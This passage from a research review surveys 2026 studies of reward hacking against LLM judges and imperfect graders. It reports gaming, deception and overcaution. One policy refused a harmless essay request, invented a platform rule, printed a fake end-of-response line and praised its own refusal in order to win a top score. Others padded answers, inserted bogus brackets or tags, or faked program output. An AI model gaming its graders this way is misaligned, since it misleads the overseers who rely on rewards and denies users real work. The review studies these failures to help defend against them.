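Bad rubrics mattered in this study. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against those from the untrained model. The panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims.

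The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a policy can gain points by adding material. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria against errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

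After training with the weak judge, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. This suggests that roughly 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science came from using the weaker judge. The remaining 42% and 19% could come from the rubric, the strong judge's own errors or the training itself.

The ratings without a rubric may exaggerate the damage. The judges were instructed to give factual errors special attention and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, which probably made them harsher on the long answers that the rubrics had encouraged. No human readers compared the two models. Still, judges usually favor longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is notable.

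### Judges that reason before scoring

A trainer who cannot afford a large judge could have a small one reason at length before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a small judge harder to exploit. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in the Scale AI study. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team used its output to train open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

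One group of judges learned to give the score directly. The other learned to reproduce the reference's written reasoning and score, and was then trained with GRPO. The reward for each judgment was 1 − e²/81, where e is the difference between the judge's score and the reference's. A judge that gives 5 when the reference gives 8 gets a reward of 1 − 9/81, or 0.89. The GRPO stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%.

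The team then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the scores the reference gave the policies as training continued.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
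| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14 billion, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | keep rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | keep rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without copying | 85.1 | similar to score-only judges |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | similar to score-only judges |

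Every judge that gave only a score led to severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak, as larger reward models had in 2022. Agreement with the reference on the test set again failed to predict the outcome. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only policies trained against the smaller judge kept improving by the reference's scores. Rubrics written by the reference raised agreement but did not prevent the hacking.

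Longer reasoning also seemed to help. The team trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter reasoning from the reference. The version that wrote 43 tokens on average reached an agreement of 79.9 and led to more severe hacking than the one that wrote 200 tokens, which reached 86.0. The best version wrote 982 tokens. The policies trained on 32 GPUs and the reasoning judges ran on another 32, so in a full run of about 120 hours, grading took up to 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as the rest of the training. A small judge can therefore still use a lot of compute if it reasons at length.

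The rising reference scores were misleading. They grew slowly, then jumped somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The researchers read the outputs of a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and found that it had learned to fool the reference too. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that platform rules forbade such writing. It then printed a false end-of-response line, added a note praising its own refusal, and made up a rule that banned the request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real and gave the output a 9. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 outputs the team inspected.

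The reference's instructions already included rules against manipulative outputs, because the team had seen similar tricks in early trials. Several more changes to the instructions did not stop this trick. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, a higher win rate than the 85.2% of the much stronger Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy won only 39.1% of the time.

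A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, had an 86.2% win rate on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Its outputs also included invented requirements that only its own answer met. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

This makes the usual warning sign, a growing gap between the proxy and reference rewards, less reliable. Here both rewards rose together while the answers became useless, so anyone watching the gap would have thought training was going well. A gap can expose only the errors that the reference does not share. In 2022, Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

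Liu and colleagues conclude that small judges need access to the reference's reasoning to be effective. Another possible, less reassuring explanation is that a judge that copies the reference's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the reference. Judges that learned to reason on their own would have different weaknesses, so exploits that work on them would not transfer to the reference. The experiments do not separate the two explanations. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, so it is also unclear whether the same exploits would have worked on a panel of models from several companies.

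### Protecting a weak judge by changing the update

The trainer can also keep the weak judge and change how the policy learns from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) starts from the idea that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a tiny change in the answer produces a large change in the reward. For example, adding a stray bracket might turn a failing answer into a passing one. Real quality rarely changes that abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably a grading error.

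Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the squared length of the policy gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next update. Training then favors policies that can change slightly with little effect on the reward. To estimate the penalty's effect, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same rollouts, so it needs no extra answers or grades. In one set of mathematics runs, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each step became only about 1% longer.

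The team trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. For comparison, the team trained policies with a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

| Training method | 0.5-billion policy, judge | 1.5-billion policy, judge | 0.5-billion policy, rule | 1.5-billion policy, rule |
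|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Penalty on divergence | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient penalty prevented this drop and gave the best accuracy in every column of the results table. In another test with several judges, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with this penalty and a weaker judge did as well as one trained with a stronger judge and no penalty. Because the method adds little time, it may let a trainer use a cheaper judge.

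This is the clearest evidence that a weak judge need not lead to a failed run, but the grading task was easy. The judge was given the correct answer, which is not available when grading a medical answer or an essay. Even with the penalty on the gradient, policies trained on the judge's scores were 15 points less accurate than those trained with the rule at the smaller size and 8 points less accurate at the larger.

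The benefit of the divergence penalty is harder to interpret. It raised the larger policy's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, but it did not help in the 2022 experiments or prevent hacking in Liu and colleagues' runs. The table reports accuracy at the end of training, so a penalty that merely delays the policy's collapse can appear to prevent it. Stopping the unpenalized run before it collapsed might have achieved some of the same gain.

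Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient's length grew as reward hacking began, so a trainer could watch it as a warning sign at no extra cost. But they acknowledge that a judge might reward a broad range of wrong answers about equally, in which case their method could steer the policy toward those answers with no warning sign in the gradient. The invented refusals that fooled GPT-OSS-120B might be such a case, since the same trick worked on many different requests.

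## Which grading errors a policy learns to exploit

Two equally accurate graders can harm training by very different amounts. The harm from an error depends largely on whether it accepts bad work or rejects good work, whether it occurs at random or repeats on a recognizable kind of output, and whether the policy already produces that kind of output often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Two graders that are each 90% accurate

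Suppose a policy writes 1,000 rollouts. Of these, 400 are good, 500 contain ordinary mistakes and 100 are empty answers that restate the question and promise a solution. One grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of rollouts. Another grades everything correctly except the empty answers, which it always accepts. Each makes 100 errors, so both are 90% accurate. The table gives the average centered advantage of each kind of rollout, assuming every group has this mix.

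| Kind of rollout | Share | Perfect grader | Grader with random errors | Grader that accepts empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Ordinary mistake | 50% | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Empty answer | 10% | −0.40 | −0.32 | +0.50 |

The grader with random errors still pushes the policy in the right direction on all three kinds of rollout, but at 80% of full strength. In general, flipping each verdict with probability p multiplies the average centered advantage by 1 − 2p. The other grader reinforces empty answers as strongly as good ones. On hard questions, where the policy rarely writes a good answer, the empty ones would receive nearly all the reward.

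The gap between the two graders' accuracy also widens during training. If the policy learned to write only empty answers, the random grader would still be 90% accurate and would reward a tenth of them. The other grader would reward all of them, so its accuracy would be zero, though it would make no errors if the policy never wrote an empty answer.

Another grader might reject 100 of the 400 good rollouts because they present the answer in an unusual format. It is also 90% accurate. Those rollouts get an advantage of −0.30, so the policy learns to avoid the format and the errors disappear.

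### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random grading error a training run can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and flipped some of the test results. In the main experiment, each flip reversed the results of every rollout in a group, and flips were redrawn each time a prompt came up. Without flips, the policy scored 0.890 out of 1 on 90 held-out problems, averaged over two late checkpoints. Its score stayed within 0.01 of that at the tested flip rates up to 20% and within about 0.02 at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The true losses could be larger, since the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of 0.029.

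Flipping a whole group's results is a mild error because it reverses the ranking of the rollouts but still separates the same ones, so on average the policy still learns the right lesson. A judge that misreads a single rollout can scramble the ranking. Flipping results separately for each rollout or each test at a rate of 10% gave best scores of 0.864 and 0.854, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 without flips. These settings had only two runs each, but they suggest that the 20% figure is too generous for judges.

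The team also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and ended at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a smaller share of the programs the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted were correct. The team ran each judge only once, and each graded a different policy, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The team redrew the flips each time, so they could not imitate a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

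### Errors that repeat

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on what the prompt and output contain. They trained two open models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could add one flaw at a time to a perfect grader. Each run had up to 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

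| Flaw in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
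| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Repeated rejections did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In one extreme case, the grader rejected every correct answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. After a delay, both continued improving at arithmetic, though a trainer would probably not want a model that switches to Chinese. If the grader rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has no rewarded alternative, which can block learning altogether.

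Repeatedly accepting wrong answers did the most damage. With the grader that accepted approximate answers, nearly every rollout passed by about step 50, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the policy stopped learning. The two keywords had very different effects because the policy also changed the rest of its response. It opened with "Certainly" and then reasoned mostly correctly, but with "python" it wrote something like a program and made up its output.

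To predict which of these will happen, Egashira's team defines a pattern's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to the outputs containing the pattern:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain pattern t

A positive value means that outputs with the pattern are better than the others in their groups. The team trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing one three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes. When the grader has no flaw, the true reward reaches about 0.9.

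| Phrase the grader accepts | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and training on correct answers removed it before the false rewards could build up. Unlike the exposure measure, conditional advantage accounts for how much the policy loses by adopting the pattern.

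A grader that makes fewer errors can still train a worse policy. When the team halved the range of approximate answers the grader accepted, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct number, the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo. The team attributes this to the one-sided reward, which taught the policy to systematically over- or underestimate.

Inconsistent errors were less harmful. When the grader accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word. Using a perfect grader on every tenth step prevented most of the runs that would otherwise have stalled from doing so. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed a perfect grader on every second step.

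These outcomes can reverse with a different starting policy. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, the "python" flaw had no effect because the model never wrote that word. But the model could already produce nearly correct numbers, and a grader that accepted answers within 10% made its performance collapse instead of stall. All of these flaws were artificial and came from one arithmetic task, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of delays, stalls and collapses.

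### Graders that score too high or too low

A grader is optimistic if it tends to score work above its true value, and pessimistic if it tends to score it below. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a task where a program can grade explanations exactly. The task uses sets of rules that allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of login. The policy, Qwen3-4B, explains a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out which features determine each decision.

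The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of named features that matter, and recall, the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation names. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that names those three and five others has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55. Naming only the three would score 1. A grader that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision gives both explanations full marks.

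The team made seven degraded versions of the exact grader and trained the policy for 150 steps with each. The policy's score on 96 held-out cases was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | Exact score after training | Reward paid at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Works from rules that are out of date | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
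| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961, 0.975 |
| Uses Claude Haiku, a small model, to read the explanation | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 | 1.000 |
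| Checks only that the named features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

With the two graders that ignored precision, the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features. When the grader checked only that the named features were sufficient, their average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got shorter over the same runs, so watching for longer answers would not have revealed the padding.

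When the grader checked only the decision, the policy learned almost nothing. It almost always stated the right decision, so the rollouts in a group got equal rewards on 137 of the 150 steps. Its explanations got slightly worse.

The out-of-date rules did no harm, even though leaving out the most important rule gives the wrong decision for 10% of all combinations. This grader's selection error, the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, was only 0.042. Under GRPO, a grader can misjudge every score and still train the policy well if it ranks the rollouts correctly. Selection error was 0.208 for the grader that checked only whether the features were enough and 0.504, about chance, for the one that checked only the decision.

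Arunkumar's team fitted a formula to the runs:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which the rewards in a group differ. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic graders did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. Random errors can also ruin a run if there are enough of them. The policies trained with 15% misreading ended about as low as those trained with the worst optimistic grader. With ten features, that misreading rate corrupts about 80% of explanations.

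The optimistic runs, however, were much harder to recognize from the reward. The grader with 15% misreading gave less reward than the policy deserved, so a trainer would have seen a disappointing run. The optimistic graders gave almost the maximum reward while the explanations got worse. The harmless judge also gave 1.000, so a high reward does not prove there is a problem.

The team repeated the experiment with different software, two different models and several other changes. The grader that checked only whether the features were enough did damage in all ten repeated runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The team could not explain the difference. Optimistic graders again did more damage for the same amount of misranking, by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5). The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than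 its size, and it covers only small policies on one unusual task.

### Biases planted in a judge

A judge with a rubric is harder to study because nobody can compute the true score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses an ordinary judge to grade each rollout on its rubric and a second judge to look for one particular trait:

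reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the trait is present and 0 if not. The traits were certain words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. The rubric score served as the reference, so the team could tell when the two rewards diverged. The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

The team trained on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, with one planted trait per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use the blessing phrase in instruction following or the layout on medical questions, probably because it rarely produced them there.

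To explain the timing, the team calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. It is above 1 if the trait is more common in good outputs than in bad ones. If 30% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones have the trait, the ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or 1.7. The last column uses a benchmark for the same kind of task to compare each policy with one trained without the bias.

| Task and planted trait | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Change in benchmark score |
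|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 | −4.2 |
| Medicine, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | −3.0 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | −6.0 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 | −6.0 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | −11.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | −9.6 |

The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which was more common in bad outputs. The team attributes the delay to ordinary training, which discourages such a trait before the bonus can establish it. Self-praise also did the most harm in the end, leaving both policies worse than they were before training. This fits the arithmetic results, where rewarding a pattern that goes with bad answers did the most damage. A 300-step trial would have ended before self-praise took hold. Six runs cannot establish that slower exploits are more harmful, but they suggest that a short trial will tend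 to reveal the milder exploits and miss the worst ones.

Once exploitation began, the share of outputs showing the trait usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, but the layout spread more slowly. When asked directly for each trait, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference to how fast the layout spread, so a policy's ability to produce a trait seems to matter more than the size of the bonus.

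Wang's team also built a language-model agent that reads the training log to find the step at which exploitation began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late outputs, guesses what the exploit is, tests the guess by counting, and narrows down when the exploit started. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs, mostly because it placed the start of the layout exploit 82 steps late. On the other five runs it was within 16 steps.

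Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found the exploit in all six runs with each of four models, but its average error ranged from 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined outputs one step at a time missed the exploit in three runs. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. The planted traits are also easier to name than a subtle preference no one has thought to look for.

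### Mistakes that no one planted

Experiments with artificial flaws may exaggerate the danger, since their designers choose flaws that a policy can exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the errors that already exist in MBPP, the set of programming problems that Plesner's team used. The original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with those tests and five times with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. All the runs used the same 250 problems and lasted 400 steps.

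The original tests gave the policy 8.37 points more reward, but the policies were almost equally good. On 292 held-out problems, the one trained with more tests scored 0.20 points higher, and Zhang's analysis puts the likely upper limit of the difference at 0.75 points. Spending more on grading therefore made the reward more accurate but barely improved the policy's ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the additional tests. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training, and their share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models.

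Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The untrained models produced the same wrong results, and 16 sample programs per problem predicted fairly well where false rewards would occur (rank correlation 0.80). The 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different, so the policy had not settled on a trick.

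The small effect probably has another cause, though Zhang did not test it. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a wrong program for that problem only, so learning to exploit it helps the policy little on other problems. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" does so on many questions, so each false reward strengthens a habit that is also rewarded on other prompts. This would explain why errors that repeat every time had almost no effect here but ruined the arithmetic runs.

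The result covers short problems and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and five runs per set of tests cannot reliably detect differences below 1.5 points. Larger policies may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Two strong language models read programs from one of the small models without running them, and scored 0.96 and 0.90 at telling wrong programs from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Zhang had two strong models grade their own or each other's programs, the scores were only 0.59 to 0.64. The two tests used different programs, but the drop is large enough that the small-model result may not hold for larger models.

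### Which savings create exploitable errors

Grading errors are most dangerous when the judge accepts bad work, repeats the mistake across many prompts, and rewards something the policy already does or can easily learn to do. Asking a judge once instead of several times should be one of the safer ways to save on grading, because repeats remove only random errors. This is an inference, since none of these teams compared training with and without repeated verdicts. They did find that random errors had a small effect at moderate rates and a serious one when most rollouts were affected.

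Switching to a smaller judge is riskier. The 4-billion-parameter judge of Python programs led to a much worse policy than the 30-billion-parameter one, and most of the judges that Sun and colleagues tested on computer sessions erred mainly by accepting failures. Small size itself may cause the kind of error that repeats across prompts, but this is an inference, and the near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tried fooled a small judge less often than a much larger one.

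Grading that doesn't check for unnecessary or wrong material also looks dangerous. The effect was measured directly in the runs that rewarded recall without precision, where the policy padded its explanations. Extending this to rubrics is an inference, but Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, which seldom penalized errors, also led to longer and less accurate answers. Adding a few criteria that penalize irrelevant or false statements may therefore help more than using a better judge with a one-sided rubric.

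Running fewer tests on each programming problem inflated the reward but did little harm to small policies in short runs. Whether that holds for larger policies and longer tasks is unknown. Grading only the final decision also saves money, but in the authorization task it left the policy with almost nothing to learn from once it could decide correctly.

When two cheap checks err in predictable ways, the stricter one is usually the better choice, because a policy can learn to avoid answers that are repeatedly rejected, while training reinforces mistakes that earn reward. The arithmetic experiments support this for errors that depend on the form of the answer, but it does not carry over to random errors. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader randomly rejected half of its correct answers and 6.1 when it randomly accepted half of its wrong ones.

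## Retraining a distilled grader as the policy changes

A distilled grader learns from rollouts that the trainer collected before the run. Training then changes what the policy writes, so a grader that made few errors at the start can make many errors a few hundred steps later. Lyu and colleagues found that blocking a single exploit by rule helps only briefly.

The usual answer is to keep distilling during the run:

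1. Have the strong judge grade a batch of the starting policy's rollouts, and train the student on those grades.
2. Train the policy against the student for a few hundred steps.
3. Sample fresh rollouts from the policy and have the strong judge grade them.
4. Update the student on the new grades and return to step 2.

Christiano et al. (2017) also retrained a learned grader as the policy changed, using people in place of the strong judge. With retraining, the cost of the strong judge grows with the length of the run, so the saving depends on how many new grades the distilled grader needs.

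### A model in place of a scarce expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many grades it takes to retrain a distilled grader as the policy changes. They were interested in work that only a few people can judge well. A strong model stood in for the expert, which let them compare each method that used fewer grades with a run in which the expert graded every rollout.

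In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. The weak grader was a copy of the policy's starting model.

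The main measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert assigns all the scores, and the best score is the one the policy reached when the expert graded every rollout. That run raised story scores by 39 points and research plan scores by 18, so a method that raised story scores by 14 points would recover 36% of the gain on stories. The best score depends partly on the researchers' judgment, because longer training made the policy's outputs lose their variety and the researchers chose when to stop.

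With its original prompt and no updates, the weak grader recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). Even these gains depended on the expert, which checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps to find when quality began to fall.

### Updating the grader's prompt

The cheapest way to update a grader is to rewrite its instructions. Ye and Benton gave a strong model ten rollouts with both the expert's and the weak grader's critiques, and asked it for a rubric that would bring the weak grader closer to the expert. For the stories, they generated 20 candidate rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert and averaged their grades. After every 50 steps of policy training, the expert graded 100 rollouts, and if the expert's scores had dropped, the team wrote new rubrics.

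For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert grades, roughly 50 times fewer than grading everything would take. For research plans, it also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer grades, but the weak grader's original prompt recovered 39%. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds of story writing, the weak grader gave almost every story close to full marks even with a new rubric, which left GRPO few differences to learn from.

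Most of the expert's grades went on measurement. Each rubric used ten graded rollouts, but choosing among the candidates took up to 800 for stories and 960 for research plans. The team compared the candidates by how well their advantages matched the expert's within each group of rollouts, and found that a clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 grades. The reason for using advantages is a simple approximation of what one training step does to the expert's score:

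expected change ≈ η × average of (expert's score × weak grader's advantage)

Here η is the step size. If the expert gives four stories 60, 50, 50 and 40 and the weak grader's advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average product of score and advantage is (60 − 40) / 4 = 5, and the step should help. If the weak grader swaps the best and worst stories, the average is −5. The measure was useful for choosing between similar rubrics, but a related estimate based on the actual training updates was poor at predicting when a run would fail. It usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. The researchers suspect this is because quality can collapse suddenly, through rambling, invented facts or excessive length.

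They also tried to choose more informative rollouts for the expert to grade, either those on which the weak grader's repeated grades varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better grader than random selection. Two rubrics written from the same rollouts differed more than the selection methods did, so chance variation in writing the rubric mattered more than the choice of examples. A rubric also has room for only five to ten graded examples, which limits how much selection can help. The test covered only prompt updates, but selection has mattered when trainers use strong checks to correct the rewards of individual rollouts.

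### Fine-tuning on written feedback

Training the weak grader to reproduce the expert's complete critique and score worked much better. The team repeated this training at fixed intervals with fresh rollouts.

| Setting | Expert grades before training | Expert grades per update | Training steps between updates | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
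| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, the heavy setting used about 3 times fewer expert grades than grading everything, and the ultra-light setting used up to 20 times fewer. For research plans, fine-tuning closed the whole gap with 10 times fewer. The ultra-light setting matched the light one using a third of the grades, partly because the student made nine passes over its data instead of three. Both got worse in later rounds because training became unstable. The team thinks different settings might prevent this.

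The first batch must be large because fine-tuning on only a few examples makes the grader worse. Its agreement with the expert fell at first and rose above its starting level only with thousands of examples. A trainer who tested the loop with a few hundred grades could wrongly conclude that the loop does not work.

One variant of the student was trained only on the expert's scores. It had as much data as the heavy setting and was also updated regularly, but the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the student's agreement with the expert on the current rollouts, but the agreement then fell quickly. A likely reason is that many different rules can produce the same scores. A student given only a score of 42 can learn that long stories score badly, while a critique that mentions a broken plot identifies the actual fault. Another variant, trained on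 the expert's critiques without the scores, did as well as a student trained on both with the same amount of data.

The score-only student also graded differently, giving a number without any reasoning, so the experiment does not separate the effect of training on critiques from the effect of reasoning before each verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that small judges that learned to reason without copying a stronger model were about as easy to exploit as judges that gave only a score, which suggests that the content of the critiques matters.

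The figures warrant caution because the team ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and even runs with identical data varied noticeably. The expert was also a language model, whose critiques may be easier for another language model to imitate than a person's.

### A policy that has already gone wrong

Ye and Benton checked for decline so often because they found it hard to reverse. After the policy had trained against the first rubric for 350 steps, new rubrics generally agreed less with the expert than rubrics had at the start. GRPO may add to the problem, because if all eight stories in a group share a fault, even a perfect grader provides little training signal against it.

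Starting again from the original policy worked better. The team took the fine-tuned graders from each round of one run and used each to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, without updating the grader further. The graders from the second and third rounds closed the full gap, but the first-round grader, which was fine-tuned only on the starting policy's stories, did not.

All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories similar to the starting policy's, so comparing them before training would not have shown a difference. They differed only after several hundred steps, when the later graders' agreement with the expert held up better. This is good evidence that a grader distilled once goes out of date. It also suggests that after a failed run, the trainer can discard the policy, keep the grader and train again without collecting more expert grades.

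### What the expert's grades cost

Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts. The expert reads 2,000 tokens for each grade and writes 1,500, which at the strong judge's assumed prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens costs

2,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 + 1,500 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.038

The table also prices a human expert who spends 15 minutes on each grade at $100 an hour, or $25 a grade.

| Method | Share of gap recovered | Expert grades | Cost with a model as the expert | Cost with a human expert |
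|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades every rollout | 100% | 100,000 | $3,800 | $2,500,000 |
| Prompt updates, stories (50 times fewer) | up to 35% | 2,000 | $76 | $50,000 |
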